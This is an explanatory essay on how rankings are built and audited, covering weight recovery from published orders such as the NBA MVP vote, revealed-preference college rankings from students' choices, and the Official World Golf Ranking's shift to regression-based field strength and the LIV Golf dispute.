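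The most instructive test used the 2022–23 vote for the NBA's Most Valuable Player. Each member of a panel of sportswriters and broadcasters names five players, who get 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points. The voting rules are public, but they don't show how much the panel cares about rebounds or blocked shots. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of eight statistics that would reproduce the order of the thirteen players who received votes. None did so exactly. The best one got the first five players right and misplaced the other eight by a total of six places. The researchers then repeated the search with the weight on points scored capped at 10 percent.

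| Statistic, standardised | Best weights | Best weights with points capped |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 26% | 0% |
| Rebounds | 30% | 0% |
| Assists | 0% | 0% |
| Steals | 0% | 9% |
| Blocks | 5% | 70% |
| Field goal percentage | 19% | 7% |
| Three-point percentage | 5% | 3% |
| Free throw percentage | 15% | 11% |
| Total places out of position | 6 | 6 |

One formula gives weight to scoring and rebounding, which suggests that the panel rewards them. The other has exactly the same error but gives neither any weight and puts 70 percent on blocks. Thirteen players are too few to determine eight weights. The researchers suggest two possible explanations, and the weights are consistent with both. The panel may have an implicit bias towards centres and forwards, who tend to block more shots than guards, or the best centres and forwards may just have had a better season.

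### How it compares with regression and other methods

A larger test used 22,840 player-seasons since 1979–80, ranked by the Player Efficiency Rating, a complicated published formula that also uses a few statistics beyond the eight. A weighted sum of the eight statistics could reproduce the top five exactly, but no more than that.

The researchers compared RankHow with four alternatives:

- **Linear regression** predicts each player's rank from the statistics. Its error grew as the researchers added more low-ranked players, because it tries to get their order right too.
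- **Ordinal regression** penalises wrongly ordered pairs by the difference in their scores. It came close to the best possible error when the formula had only three statistics.
- **Random sampling** tries as many sets of weights as it can in the time that RankHow takes. It also came close with three statistics, but more statistics mean a much larger space to sample from, and its error showed no clear trend.
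- **AdaRank**, which combines many simple rankers, did worse than plain regression in every experiment because it kept choosing the same statistic.

With five or more statistics, RankHow found weights that ranked the top three perfectly. The paper also explains that ordinal regression can go badly wrong because it measures error in scores rather than positions. If the top 100 scores are nearly identical, moving the first ten items down 90 places each may add less than 0.1 to the score error, about the same as swapping two neighbours whose scores differ by 0.1. Yet moving the ten items produces a total position error of 1,800 places, compared with 2 for the swap.

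RankHow is almost certain to do at least as well as regression in such a comparison, because it minimises the same error that the researchers measure. They also measured that error on the list they had used to fit the weights. The results therefore show that RankHow describes an existing list better than regression does, which is what an auditor needs, but they don't show that its weights would predict next season's vote. The previous section's warnings about small samples also apply here.

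The exact search is also slow, because the top ten of 22,840 players require up to about 228,000 yes-or-no variables. For longer lists, the researchers start from the weights that ordinal regression finds and search only close to them, so they can no longer guarantee that no better weights exist. This narrower search took two minutes on an artificial dataset of a million items, and in the researchers' tests on artificial data it cut ordinal regression's error by 17 percent.

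Rounding can also cause errors. In a test with ten players, a solver with too fine a setting behaved as if it had found a perfect ranking, but sorting the players by its weights gave a different order. Users can catch such errors by redoing the sort.

### Auditing a ranking whose formula is secret

An outsider who has the indicators and the published order can use these methods without the publisher's cooperation. The result is most conclusive when no positive weights can reproduce the order. In the hiring example, A beats C on both indicators, so only three of the six possible orders are consistent with positive weights. If the committee had ranked C above A, an auditor would know that it had used something other than a positive weighting of these two scores.

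Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, describe one possible reason why weights alone can't explain a ranking. In their example, a university ranks eight applicants who have an entrance test score and an SAT score. An applicant with scores of 6.0 and 3.2 comes fourth, and one with 6.9 and 4.2 comes seventh. No positive weights can produce that order, because the lower-ranked applicant has higher scores on both tests. The university doubles the test score, adds the SAT score and then gives 5 extra points to applicants from underprivileged backgrounds, but it publishes neither the bonus nor who received it.

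Their method searches for weights and bonuses together, and it ran on a real dataset of about 300,000 records. The user has to limit the number of groups or people who can get a bonus, since a separate bonus for every applicant could explain any ranking. Even then, the size of the bonus is uncertain, because with the university's actual weights and groups, any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 points gives the same order.

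Yan and colleagues suggest that if a university must give everyone in a group the same bonus, and no formula with a uniform bonus fits its ranking, this is evidence that the university broke the rule. That conclusion is premature if the auditor lacks some of the indicators, because an interview score that the university never released would also leave no formula that fits.

Other audits look for bias without recovering the weights. Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, test whether a ranking still depends on gender or race after accounting for relevant qualifications. The test works even when the secret formula isn't a weighted sum, but its result also depends on having data on all the relevant qualifications. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collected search results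 for many occupations, inferred the gender and race of the people listed, and compared how much exposure each group received. If such an audit finds a disparity, recovered weights can suggest where it comes from.

An institution with a narrower complaint can search for weights that would have helped it. Before RankHow, Chen, Manolios and Riedewald had built a tool that looks for alternative weights that would put a given item in the top $k$. *Why Not Yet* describes the tool as a response to weights that seem unfair to particular people or organisations. A college just outside a cut-off could use it to show how small a change in the weights would let it in. As with Dasdan and colleagues' search, the argument is persuasive only if the alternative weights are reasonable.

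### Learning from a biased ranking

Weights learned from an earlier ranking are judged by how closely they reproduce it. The most serious objection to this method is that the weights inherit the earlier ranking's judgements, including the bad ones, while appearing to have been discovered from data.

Suppose a committee used to take 5 points off every applicant who had earned a degree at evening college. A new compiler drops that rule and learns weights from the committee's old lists, using the number of years each applicant took to finish the degree as one of the indicators. Full-time students took four years and evening students took eight, so a penalty of 1.25 points per year reproduces the old rule exactly. A sign constraint wouldn't prevent this, because most people would agree that finishing sooner should, if anything, count in an applicant's favor.

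Discarding close pairs, as the clinical study does, doesn't solve this problem either. It removes pairs that a physician might have ordered differently on another day. But if physicians consistently underrate how ill some group of patients is, the remaining pairs still contain that bias, and more data of the same kind would only make the learned weights reproduce it more exactly.

The earlier ranking can also affect data that seem independent of it. Joachims noticed that people rarely click on links far down a list, however relevant they are. In data from an earlier search engine, three ranking methods of clearly different quality had almost the same average click position, between 6.0 and 6.3. Joachims therefore used clicks only to compare links with each other. If someone clicks the first, third and seventh links, the third is probably more relevant than the second, and the seventh is probably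 more relevant than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth.

These comparisons all contradict the order on the screen, so training on them does not reward a formula for repeating the old ranking. But a formula that reversed every list would satisfy all of them, so someone has to add a constraint or other data to prevent this. Old university rankings can also influence the data used for new ones, since academics who answer a reputation survey and students who choose a college may have read last year's list. Models of paired choices, which learn from students' decisions, have to account for this influence too.

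Defenders of learned weights can reply that the judgements were already in the ranking and that the weights make them visible. A committee that has never written down its rules can't easily defend or correct them. In the evening college example, anyone who reads the new formula can ask why an extra year of study lowers a score by 1.25 points, which nobody could have asked from the old lists alone. This is a good reason to fit weights to a ranking when the aim is to examine it.

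A critic who saw only the first formula for the MVP vote would accuse the panel of ignoring defence, while the second formula would suggest that the panel cared about little else. An auditor can safely report only what holds for every formula that fits about equally well. The hiring example supports a strong conclusion that, if both scores count in a candidate's favour, a point of aptitude was worth more than three points of experience. The MVP vote supports a much weaker one, because the weight on blocks could be anywhere from 5 to 70 percent, or possibly outside that range. An auditor can find such limits by capping one weight at a time and checking whether the error rises.

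The reply is an even weaker defence of using the weights to rank new people. A compiler who has seen the penalty for slow degrees and keeps it has adopted the old committee's rule and should answer for it. Deleting the indicator may not be enough, because if evening students also have fewer internships, the algorithm can shift part of the penalty to internships the next time it runs.

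## Ranking colleges from students' choices

A compiler can rank colleges by where students enrol when they have offers from several, instead of fitting weights to an existing ranking. No publisher controls these choices. Avery, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *A Revealed Preference Ranking of U.S. Colleges and Universities*, treat each decision as a tournament in which the chosen college beats every other college that offered the student a place. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they do.

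### From choices to scores

In the model, each college $j$ has a desirability $\theta_j$ that is the same for every student, and each student adds a random personal taste. Under a standard assumption about how those tastes vary, a student with offers from the colleges in $S$ picks college $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{\theta_k}}$$

When a student has only two offers, this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is closely related to the formula used for chess ratings. The college's strength is $e^{\theta_j}$.

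Suppose 75 of 100 students with offers from A and B choose A, and 60 of 100 with offers from B and C choose B. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is one and a half times as strong as C. A should therefore be 4.5 times as strong as C, and 82 percent of students with offers from both should choose A, even if no student has yet had to choose between them. The same reasoning ranks colleges that rarely compete directly.

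Now suppose 100 students do choose between A and C, and only 70 pick A. No three strengths fit all the results, so the compiler looks for the ones that make the observed choices most probable. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which applies the same model to research proposals, gives a procedure that starts with every strength at 1. For each of a college's opponents, the number of contests between the two is divided by the sum of their current strengths. The college's new strength is its total number of wins divided by the sum of these results. A has 145 wins, so its new strength is 145/(100/2 + 100/2), or 1.45. B gets 0.85 and C gets 0.70. After further rounds, the strengths settle at a ratio of 2.94 to 1.24 to 1, and the logarithms of these numbers, 1.08, 0.22 and 0, are the scores.

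| Contest | Observed wins | Wins the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 70% |
| B against C | 60% | 55% |
| A against C | 70% | 75% |

Avery and colleagues rank colleges from students' choices without needing data on graduation rates or class sizes. They say their ranking implicitly weights such characteristics by how much students care about them. But the model estimates only each college's total appeal, so nobody can look up how much class size counted.

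### Adjusting for price, distance and family

A student may choose a college because of a scholarship that most applicants don't get. To allow for this, Avery and colleagues added ten characteristics that vary from student to student, so that a college's appeal to student $i$ became

$$\theta_j + \delta_1 x_{ij1} + \dots + \delta_{10} x_{ij10}$$

Four characteristics concern cost (tuition, grants, loans and paid work), three concern geography (distance, home state and home region), and three record whether the student's father, mother or sibling attended the college. The $\delta$ coefficients are learned weights, but they don't enter the ranking. They remove the effect of unusual offers, while a college's average price remains part of its desirability.

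An extra $10,000 in grants multiplied the odds of choosing a college by about 2.4. Between two equally desirable colleges, a student would therefore pick the one with the grant about 70 percent of the time. A sibling's attendance at one of the two raised the chance of choosing it from 50 to 64 percent, and a father's attendance raised it to 62 percent. The effects of tuition, geography and a mother's attendance were too small to distinguish from zero.

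These coefficients are a poor guide to what students value. In an earlier version with the same title, Avery, Glickman and colleagues (2004) used the same survey and found that a dollar of grants had more than twice the effect of a dollar of loans. In the published article, loans have slightly more effect than grants, which is hard to believe because students must repay loans. In the earlier version, the researchers cautioned against reading much into the estimates, since students who care most about price may seek out colleges that offer discounts.

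The adjustment barely changes the ranking overall. The rankings with and without it have a correlation of 0.99, but the University of Miami falls from 37th to 58th with the adjustment.

### The students and the resulting order

The data came from a survey of students who finished high school in 2000. Counsellors at 510 high schools each picked ten students at random from the top of the class, and 3,240 students at 396 schools gave full answers. Their average SAT score was at the 90th percentile, 45 percent attended private schools, and nearly half applied to at least one Ivy League college. Avery and colleagues ranked 110 colleges that had competed for students from at least six of the country's nine regions, leaving out the military academies. Half of the colleges had 57 contests or fewer.

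The table shows the top ten. The last column is based on lists of favourite colleges that the students wrote in the autumn, before they knew which colleges would admit them. The first college on each list counts as the winner.

| College | Score | Rank | Rank in 2004 version | Rank from stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 9.13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Caltech | 8.77 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Yale | 8.52 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
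| MIT | 8.16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Stanford | 8.11 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Princeton | 8.02 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Brown | 7.01 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Columbia | 6.77 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Amherst | 6.61 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Dartmouth | 6.57 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Unlike the big publishers, the researchers measured how uncertain the order was. They simulated 6,000 sets of scores consistent with the data and counted how often one college came out ahead of another. Harvard came out ahead of Yale in 98 percent of the sets but ahead of Caltech in only 70 percent. For colleges in the top ten, the researchers were about 75 percent confident that each belonged above the one or two just below it. For those ranked 21st to 40th, they were 55 to 60 percent confident, which is little better than chance. They estimate that about two-thirds of this drop in confidence came from having less data on the lower-ranked colleges, so a larger survey would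 help.

When the 2004 version of the student-choice ranking appeared, U.S. News had Harvard and Princeton tied for first (Honawar, 2004, *New Rankings Rely on Choice*). The published version of the student-choice ranking puts Princeton sixth, and a student choosing only between the two would pick Harvard 75 percent of the time. That doesn't make the tie a mistake, because U.S. News was trying to measure quality rather than students' preferences.

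The ranking more directly challenges two measures of popularity that U.S. News then used, the admission rate and the yield (the share of admitted students who enrol). The University of Pennsylvania was 12th by students' choices but 104th by admission rate. Harvard was 139th by yield, because many colleges that admit nearly everyone also enrol nearly everyone they admit.

### How hard it is to manipulate

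A college can lower its admission rate by encouraging applications from students with no chance of getting in, and raise its yield by rejecting strong applicants who will probably go elsewhere. The 2004 version by Avery and colleagues suggests that Princeton did the latter. Its admission rate rose to 20 percent for applicants at the 93rd percentile of SAT scores, fell to 10 percent at the 98th, where competition from other top colleges was toughest, and then rose again. This evidence is only suggestive, since admissions officers look at much more than SAT scores.

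In the choice model, a college doesn't raise its score on average by rejecting applicants who will probably enroll elsewhere. If the model gives the college a probability $p$ of winning a student, its score rises in proportion to $1-p$ when it wins and falls in proportion to $p$ when it loses. A college with a 5 percent chance against Harvard gains 0.95 from a win and loses 0.05 from a loss. Over many students, the gains and losses average out to zero, provided the 5 percent is accurate.

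Avery and colleagues tested this by simulating admissions in which each college rejected every applicant who also had an offer from a significantly higher-ranked college. The colleges rejected 19 percent of the students they had actually admitted, and more than 80 percent of the colleges moved by at most one place in the ranking.

Avery went too far in telling Honawar that colleges could not manipulate the model at all. The simulation covers colleges that reject applicants, but a college could also discourage lukewarm students from applying, perhaps by requiring a long extra essay. Most of the students it admitted would then already prefer it, and it would win more contests without becoming more attractive. The 2004 version acknowledges that specialised colleges may benefit from such self-selection without trying, and singles out Caltech, whose applicants are unusually committed to mathematics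 and science.

Protecting the ranking against targeted discounts also requires data on every student's aid offers. Without those data, a publisher would reward a college for using discounts to win students from its rivals.

### Who applies, and what they have read

The model has a problem when a student prefers college A and has a fair chance of admission there, but applies only to B. Early decision encourages this, because B gives applicants a better chance if they promise to enrol. At the six top-ten colleges that offered it, about 30 percent of the admitted students in the survey were admitted through early decision, and they provide no information for the ranking. Students who don't apply to colleges that would certainly reject them cause little trouble, since the model can still compare colleges through the contests that do take place.

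The researchers used students' stated preferences to check how much early decision distorts the ranking. These produced the same top eight colleges as the real choices, in a different order, and the two full rankings had a correlation of 0.82. The researchers conclude that early decision distorts the ranking "only very slightly". This is reasonable for the top eight but much less so further down. Wellesley was 11th by choices and 33rd by stated preferences, Reed was 71st and 18th, and Scripps moved 72 places, from last to 38th. Small samples must account for some of these gaps, but a college whose two ranks differ as much as Scripps's has good reason to doubt both.

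Echenique and Olabisi (2025), in *Prestige in Numbers*, give an example of how self-selection can mislead. Most students rank engineering school B above engineering school D, but the few who apply to both prefer D. The model uses only those few students' choices, so it ranks D first. To avoid depending on admission offers, they use data on where more than 490,000 people sent their scores on the GMAT, a business school admissions test. They assume that people with higher scores aim for better programmes, so a programme ranks high if its share of applicants rises with the score. This method covers weak applicants as well as strong ones, but its assumption makes prestige almost the same thing as selectivity.

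Aryal, Morrill and Troyan (2022), in *Desirable Rankings*, cite evidence that U.S. News rankings also influence applicants' choices. The model can't correct for this, because a college's U.S. News rank is the same for every applicant, so its effect becomes part of $\theta_j$. A ranking built from choices may therefore partly reflect the weights that U.S. News's editors chose, and agreement between the two rankings is weak evidence that either is right.

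### Later rankings from choices

Parchment, a company that handles students' transcripts, turned the idea into an annual list. The first edition used the decisions of 12,300 students with Parchment accounts, according to Adams's *New Approach to College Ranking Based on Student Choice* (2011). The 2013 edition drew on more than 200,000 acceptances, according to Tech & Learning's *Student Choice College Rankings released*. In *Student Choice College Rankings* (2022), Parchment described the list as being in its 11th year. The list uses the Elo rating system from chess, which gives a college more points for an unexpected win than for a predictable one.

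Parchment had far more data than the original survey, but students volunteered the data, and some results are odd. The U.S. Air Force Academy ranked 10th in 2013. It charges no tuition, and few people apply to a military academy unless they are keen to go, so it has the same advantage as Caltech, but to a greater degree. Parchment's *Students Choose Military Schools over Ivies* (2014) also reports that Harvey Mudd College fell from 8th to 23rd, although a college's real appeal seldom changes that fast.

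*Sorting Big Data by Revealed Preference with Application to College Ranking* (2020) used figures from Parchment and another website, Niche. It found Harvard ahead of Stanford by 56 percent to 44, whereas the scores from the 2000 survey imply a lead of nearly three to one. Some preferences were also circular. If most students prefer college A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score per college can represent those preferences.

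The method can fail badly on small datasets. Aryal and colleagues adapted it to Chilean medical and dental programmes, with fewer than 1,700 applicants a year. In their rankings, the Catholic University's medical programme, widely considered the best in the country, ranged from 4th to 20th place over four years. They blame the data, which did not include tuition, rather than the method. Their version also controlled for each programme's selectivity, which may have removed much of the desirability it was supposed to measure.

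Their own method uses students' ranked lists to find which programmes each student preferred to the one they got. It first swaps places between students who would both gain, so that personal tastes count for less. It ranked the Catholic University first in all four years.

### Popularity, quality and grounds for complaint

Metrick, one of the four researchers behind the American ranking, told The Pennsylvania Gazette that existing measures were "essentially an arbitrary collection". A ranking based on students' choices avoids arbitrary percentages, but someone still decides whose choices count, and that decision can matter as much as a weight. Among students planning to study the humanities, Yale came first, and Caltech and MIT dropped out of the top 25. Among those planning to study engineering, mathematics or physical science, Caltech was second and MIT fourth. Surveying more future engineers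 would raise Caltech's overall score, much as a heavier weight on research might in another ranking.

The researchers say that desirability need not match educational quality. They defend measuring it partly by comparing their ranking to Zagat's restaurant guides, which pool many people's experience. But Zagat's reviewers have eaten at the restaurant, while these students choose a college before taking any classes there. A college might rise in the ranking at once by building a better gym, but improving its teaching would not help until applicants heard about it. Choice is therefore an excellent target for predicting enrolment but a doubtful one for advising students.

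A college that thinks its rank is unfair can't attack a published weight, as Yale's law dean could, because there isn't one. Scripps, ranked last, could reasonably ask how many contests its rank is based on and why students' stated preferences put it so much higher. Miami could challenge the adjustment that lowered it 21 places. Brigham Young, ranked 21st overall, might prefer a separate ranking for Mormon students. The researchers believe it especially attracts these students but could not identify them because the survey didn't ask about religion.

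A college would find it harder to check the data, because it knows whom it admitted and who enrolled but often not which other offers its applicants had, and the survey identified students only by random numbers. The compiler can answer for the sample, the adjustments and the rules for including colleges. If those are sound, a college's remaining complaint is with the students who turned it down, and the compiler can't resolve it.

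## The world golf ranking: from assigned to estimated tournament values

The student-choice ranking uses chains of contests with other colleges to compare colleges that rarely compete for the same students. The Official World Golf Ranking (OWGR) has the same problem because it ranks men from 24 tours (separate circuits of tournaments), many of whom never play each other. Until August 2022, officials assigned part of a tournament's value based on its tour. A regression now estimates the strength of each field, but officials still make many other decisions about the ranking.

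The ranking matters mainly because it helps decide who gets to play. Sports Illustrated's *Jon Rahm Calls New Official World Golf Ranking System 'Laughable'* reports that all four major championships, the sport's most important events, use it to help choose their fields. In 2019 the Masters and the British Open took the top 50 and the U.S. Open the top 60, as Ferguson reported in *PGA Tour study shows disparity in ranking points*. Charles Howell III, who had just returned to the top 50 after 11 years, told Ferguson that the ranking got the first 35 to 40 players right but also needed to get numbers 40 to 100 right.

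### How the old system valued a tournament

A tournament's strength of field came mostly from entrants in the world's top 200. The world's No. 1 added 45 points, No. 2 added 37, players ranked 81st to 100th added 2 each, and those ranked 101st to 200th added 1 each. Players below that added nothing. Leading players from the home tour also earned the tournament a bonus, based on the previous year's money list, according to Golf News Net's *How the Official World Golf Ranking works* (2020). A fixed scale then turned the total into points for each finishing position.

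Officials also assigned minimums. Martin (2021), in *Five things to know about the new Official World Golf Ranking*, explains that the winner of any event on the American PGA Tour or the European Tour (now the DP World Tour) got at least 24 points, however weak the field. Each tour's designated flagship event had its own minimum.

Ferguson compares two tournaments from the same week in March 2019. The Players Championship in Florida had a strength of 882, and the Kenya Open had 17. Tommy Fleetwood tied for fifth in Florida and earned 16.53 points, while Guido Migliozzi won in Kenya and earned 24. Justin Harding, who tied for second in Kenya, rose to 48th in the world, which gave him a reasonable chance of a Masters invitation.

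The minimums were meant to let golfers climb the ranking without moving to America, because Ferguson thought it would be bad for world golf if everyone had to. That is a respectable reason for awarding extra points. But the points were supposed to measure performance, and a golfer who ranked 51st because someone else had received extra points could not tell that from the list.

### The test for bias

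Broadie and Rendleman (2013), in *Are the official world golf rankings biased?*, call a ranking unbiased if otherwise identical golfers on different tours get about the same rank. They used scores from 2002 to 2010. Their working paper, as quoted in The Sand Trap's *2014 Ryder Cup Discussion Thread*, lists six major tours and two developmental ones.

They compared the official ranking with two others. One estimated each golfer's skill from his scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the course in each round. The other, the Sagarin method, used wins, losses, ties and score differences among golfers in the same tournaments. Neither took account of which tour a golfer belonged to.

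The official ranking placed PGA Tour golfers an average of 26 to 37 places lower than the score-based ranking did, relative to golfers on other tours. The Sagarin comparison gave a similar result, and the bias persisted throughout the period. Shackelford, in *The Official World Golf Rankings are significantly biased*, repeats the example of Pat Perez, who was 95th by estimated skill but 195th in the official ranking.

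Part of a gap like Perez's may be legitimate, because the official ranking rewards high finishes and the skill estimate rewards low average scores. An erratic golfer can win more often than a steady one with the same average. But this would explain a gap between whole tours only if one tour had far more erratic golfers. The bias was also largest for golfers ranked between 40th and 120th in skill, a range that includes the cut-offs for entry to the majors.

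The PGA Tour said in 2012 that it would pass the study on to the ranking's technical committee, according to Shackelford's *How to win more world ranking points*. Six years later the tour commissioned its own study from two mathematicians, who found that other tours were getting too many points. The ranking's officials began their own analysis around the same time and announced a new system in August 2021. Billy Schroder, a PGA Tour vice president on the technical committee, said that the assigned values had put "some level of bias in the system", as quoted in theScore's *World golf ranking system being overhauled in 2022*.

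Broadie was instrumental in developing the replacement, which makes the new system harder to test. Comparing it with score-based skill estimates would now be partly circular, because it uses the same kind of estimate to value tournaments. The Sagarin comparison would be more independent.

### From scores to points

OWGR's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the data for any two-year period at about 250,000 scores by 8,600 players in 2,800 rounds. The first step is a fixed effects regression, which in its usual form is

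$$\text{score}_{ir} = a_i + d_r + e_{ir}$$

where $a_i$ is the usual level of player $i$, $d_r$ is the difficulty of round $r$ and $e_{ir}$ is everything else, such as luck. The regression estimates all the levels and difficulties together.

Suppose that P scores 70 and Q scores 72 in a round in Florida, and that Q then scores 66 and R scores 67 in a round in Kazakhstan. Judging by Q's scores, the second round was 6 strokes easier. R's 67 is therefore equivalent to a 73 in Florida, which is 3 strokes behind P, even though P and R have never played against each other.

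The comparison depends on golfers who travel. If Q was jet-lagged in Kazakhstan and would normally have scored 64, the round was really eight strokes easier and R is five strokes behind P. More data would average out Q's luck, but if travel usually makes golfers play below their best, the regression would still overrate the tours they visit. The same problem could have biased Broadie and Rendleman's estimates, in a direction that depends on who travelled where.

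OWGR uses the adjusted scores to calculate each player's Strokes Gained World Rating. It then simulates tournaments to find how many ranking points a player with a given rating earns on average, and credits him with that many Performance Points. The Field Rating is the sum of these points over everyone entered, and roughly equals the total ranking points the tournament awards. Players with ten or fewer recorded scores each add 0.01 to the Field Rating.

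The example below uses invented Performance Points for two tournaments. The winners' shares are approximately those in OWGR's *How the Ranking System Works*, where the winner gets a larger share when the field has 80 players or fewer.

| | Performance Points each | Tournament East | Tournament West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite players | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Strong players | 3 | 16 | 40 |
| Ordinary players | 1 | 26 | 100 |
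| Number of players | | 50 | 140 |
| Field Rating | | 138 | 220 |
| Winner's share | | 21% | 17% |
| Winner's points | | 29.0 | 37.4 |

West pays its winner more, although it has no elite players and its average entrant is worth 1.57 points against 2.76 in East. This looks absurd, but there are also far more people to beat. Suppose a player's chance of winning equals his Performance Points $p$ divided by the Field Rating $F$. If the winner's share is $s$, the points he can expect from winning are

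$$\frac{p}{F} \times sF = sp$$

The Field Rating cancels out, so on this assumption a player gains nothing by picking a weaker field. If the winner's share were 17 percent in both tournaments, an elite player could expect 1.36 points from winning in either. East's smaller field gives the winner a larger share, which raises the expected points there to 1.68.

### What officials still set

The regression and the simulations settle the strength of a field. OWGR's officials set the rules that turn results into a ranking:

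| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Results that count | The last 104 weeks |
| Loss of value over time | None for 13 weeks, then 1/92 of the original points each week |
| Winner of a major | 100 points |
| Winner of The Players Championship | 80 points, which is also the maximum for any other event |
| Average | Total points divided by events played, with a minimum of 40 and only the latest 52 counting |
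| Second and later wins within 52 weeks | Bonus of up to 4 points each |
| Events that eliminate nobody at halfway ("no cut") | No points for the bottom 15 percent, except in season finales and playoffs |

A major win is worth 100 points at first and about 58 after a year. OWGR chose the 100 rather than estimating it by regression. It wants majors to carry a 25 percent premium over all other tournaments because golfers regard them as the pinnacle of the sport.

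OWGR could rank players by their Strokes Gained World Ratings, and it says such a list would predict future results efficiently. It chose not to because the list would give no extra credit for winning. The ranking is meant to reflect achievement as golfers understand it, rather than to predict results, so officials have to decide what counts as an achievement. Their decisions also affect the estimated tournament values, because the simulations use points scales that officials chose. A different scale would change how much each player adds to the value of a field.

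Outsiders can see the ratings every week, but the formula for turning them into Performance Points is unknown, according to an explainer on Sports Illustrated's site by the maker of a rival ranking. A determined outsider could probably estimate it, because each tournament's Field Rating is the sum of the Performance Points of a known list of players, all calculated with the same formula, and a season provides hundreds of these sums.

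### Rahm's objection

In November 2022, three months after the change, Jon Rahm, then fifth in the world, called the new ranking "laughable" and argued that a deeper field doesn't make a tournament better. He was in Dubai for the DP World Tour's season finale, which had 50 players, seven of them in the top 25. Sports Illustrated's *With New World Ranking Points Allocations, Field Size Matters* reports that the winner would get 21 points, while the winner of that week's RSM Classic in Georgia, which had 144 players and none from the top 25, would get 37. A year earlier, the Dubai winner got 46 points and the RSM winner 44, according to CBS Sports' *Jon Rahm blasts 'laughable' OWGR system*.

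GolfMagic's *Jon Rahm RIPS into OWGR* (2022) carried OWGR's published reply that the system now counted every player and had dropped the minimums and home ratings because they caused bias. Rory McIlroy, the world No. 1, also defended the change in Dubai, where the winner had to beat 49 other players, compared with 143 in Georgia. "It's pure numbers," McIlroy said, and events like Dubai had been getting more than they should.

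Winners then received about 18 percent of the points, so the Field Ratings must have been roughly 117 for Dubai and 206 for Georgia. That makes the average player worth 2.3 points in Dubai and 1.4 in Georgia, which means the system did rate Dubai's players higher. The disagreement is about whether 94 extra players of lower quality make a tournament that much harder to win, and results can settle it. If elite players regularly earn fewer points in small, strong fields than their Performance Points predict, Rahm is right and the system undervalues those fields. OWGR has the data to check this, and publishing the answer would be a better response than repeating that the method is mathematically justifiable.

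Keith Pelley, the DP World Tour's chief executive, told Eurosport that there would be talks about adjustments. In December 2023 OWGR raised the winner's share in small fields to 21 percent and stopped awarding points to the bottom 15 percent in most no-cut events. For Dubai in 2022, the new shares would have narrowed the gap to about 25 points against 35. EssentiallySports' *Golf Fans Brutally Criticize OWGR as Latest Scrutiny Comes to Light* describes a new complaint that followed the change: two events had almost equal Field Ratings, 283.2 and 281.6, but the winner of the no-cut event got 11.6 more points.

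The ranking was once suspected of bias against the PGA Tour and is now accused of bias toward it. A published letter, *World ranking shows PGA Tour bias* (2025), compares that year's Dubai finale with a PGA Tour event in Bermuda. Fourteen of the 52 players in Dubai were in the top 50, against two of 120 in Bermuda. But the letter's percentages imply that each field had 48 players from the top 200. The old system would have counted only those 48, while the new one also gives Bermuda some credit for its other 72 players.

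Smaller tours lost the most. Winners on the Asian Tour had typically received 14 points and now got 4 or 5. Australian Golf Digest (2021) had warned that the rich might get richer, and noted that the committee wouldn't say how particular tours had fared in its simulations. One feedback loop disappeared, since a field's strength no longer depends on the ranking points its players won in earlier events. Another remains, because high-ranked players get into the majors, which award the most points.

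### LIV Golf and the question of eligibility

LIV Golf, a Saudi-backed league, started in 2022 and signed many well-known players, later including Rahm. Its events earned no ranking points. Greg Norman, then its chief executive, tried to get some through the small MENA Tour in the Middle East and North Africa, without lasting success. OWGR formally rejected LIV in October 2023. According to Global Golf Post's *LIV Golf to Receive Limited OWGR Ranking Points*, OWGR objected to LIV's team structure, the number of players under contract regardless of results, and the limited relegation.

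Nobody seriously doubted that some of these players were among the best in the world, and the regression could have estimated how good they were from the rounds they played elsewhere. But it couldn't determine whether a league that recruits its players should count. OWGR's rules leave that decision to its governing board, which may admit a tour that fails the published standards or reject one that meets them all. In 2019 the PGA Tour and other tours had seats on that board. A rival league will distrust a board that includes its competitors, even if their representatives don't vote on its application.

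Excluding LIV events also damaged the data. Only scores from eligible tournaments enter the ratings, so a golfer who had played almost nothing but LIV events for two years would add 0.01 to any field, however good he was. A golfer whose only eligible tournaments were the majors had eight results in two years, and his average was calculated as if he had earned no points in 32 others.

On February 3, 2026, OWGR (2026) announced that LIV events would receive points that season, but only for the top ten finishers and ties. It listed the standards LIV still failed to meet: its fields averaged 57 players rather than the required 75, its events had no cuts, it offered few ways to earn a place, and players were recruited or moved between teams for reasons other than merit. According to Golf News Net's *LIV Golf events to start receiving Official World Golf Ranking points* (2026), the winner of the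 first event, in Riyadh, would get about 23 points, compared with 59 in Phoenix and 21 in Qatar that week. The Riyadh figure was too low if many LIV players lacked recent eligible scores.

Golf Today's *LIV Golf Receives OWGR Points for First Time in “Unprecedented” Ruling* reports that LIV called the restriction "unprecedented" and complained that a player in 11th place would get the same as one who finished last. Rahm said it didn't seem fair. In the announcement, OWGR's chairman, Trevor Immelman, had said that the board also had to be fair to thousands of players who earn their places on their tours.

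Immelman's reason supports some restriction, but hardly one that limits ranking points to the top ten places. The formula already allows for small fields and events without a cut, and the ordinary no-cut rule would have given points to about 48 of LIV's 57 players. It does not adjust for closed entry, but the board's announcement gives no reason why limiting points to ten places is the right adjustment. Short of going to court, LIV could only try to persuade the board to change its mind.

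The majors could bypass the ranking by admitting LIV players directly. The Open Championship had reserved a place for a leading LIV player, but in September 2026 its organisers were still reviewing whether to do so for 2027, according to 107.5 The Game's *LIV spot uncertain as 2027 Open Championship exemptions revealed* (2026). By mid-November LIV was winding down through bankruptcy. ABC News' *LIV players offered a European tour lifeline* (2026) reports that the European tour offered nine LIV players a set number of invitations, and that others, such as Bryson DeChambeau, had already earned a place on that tour. The PGA Tour still bans players for a year after their last LIV appearance.

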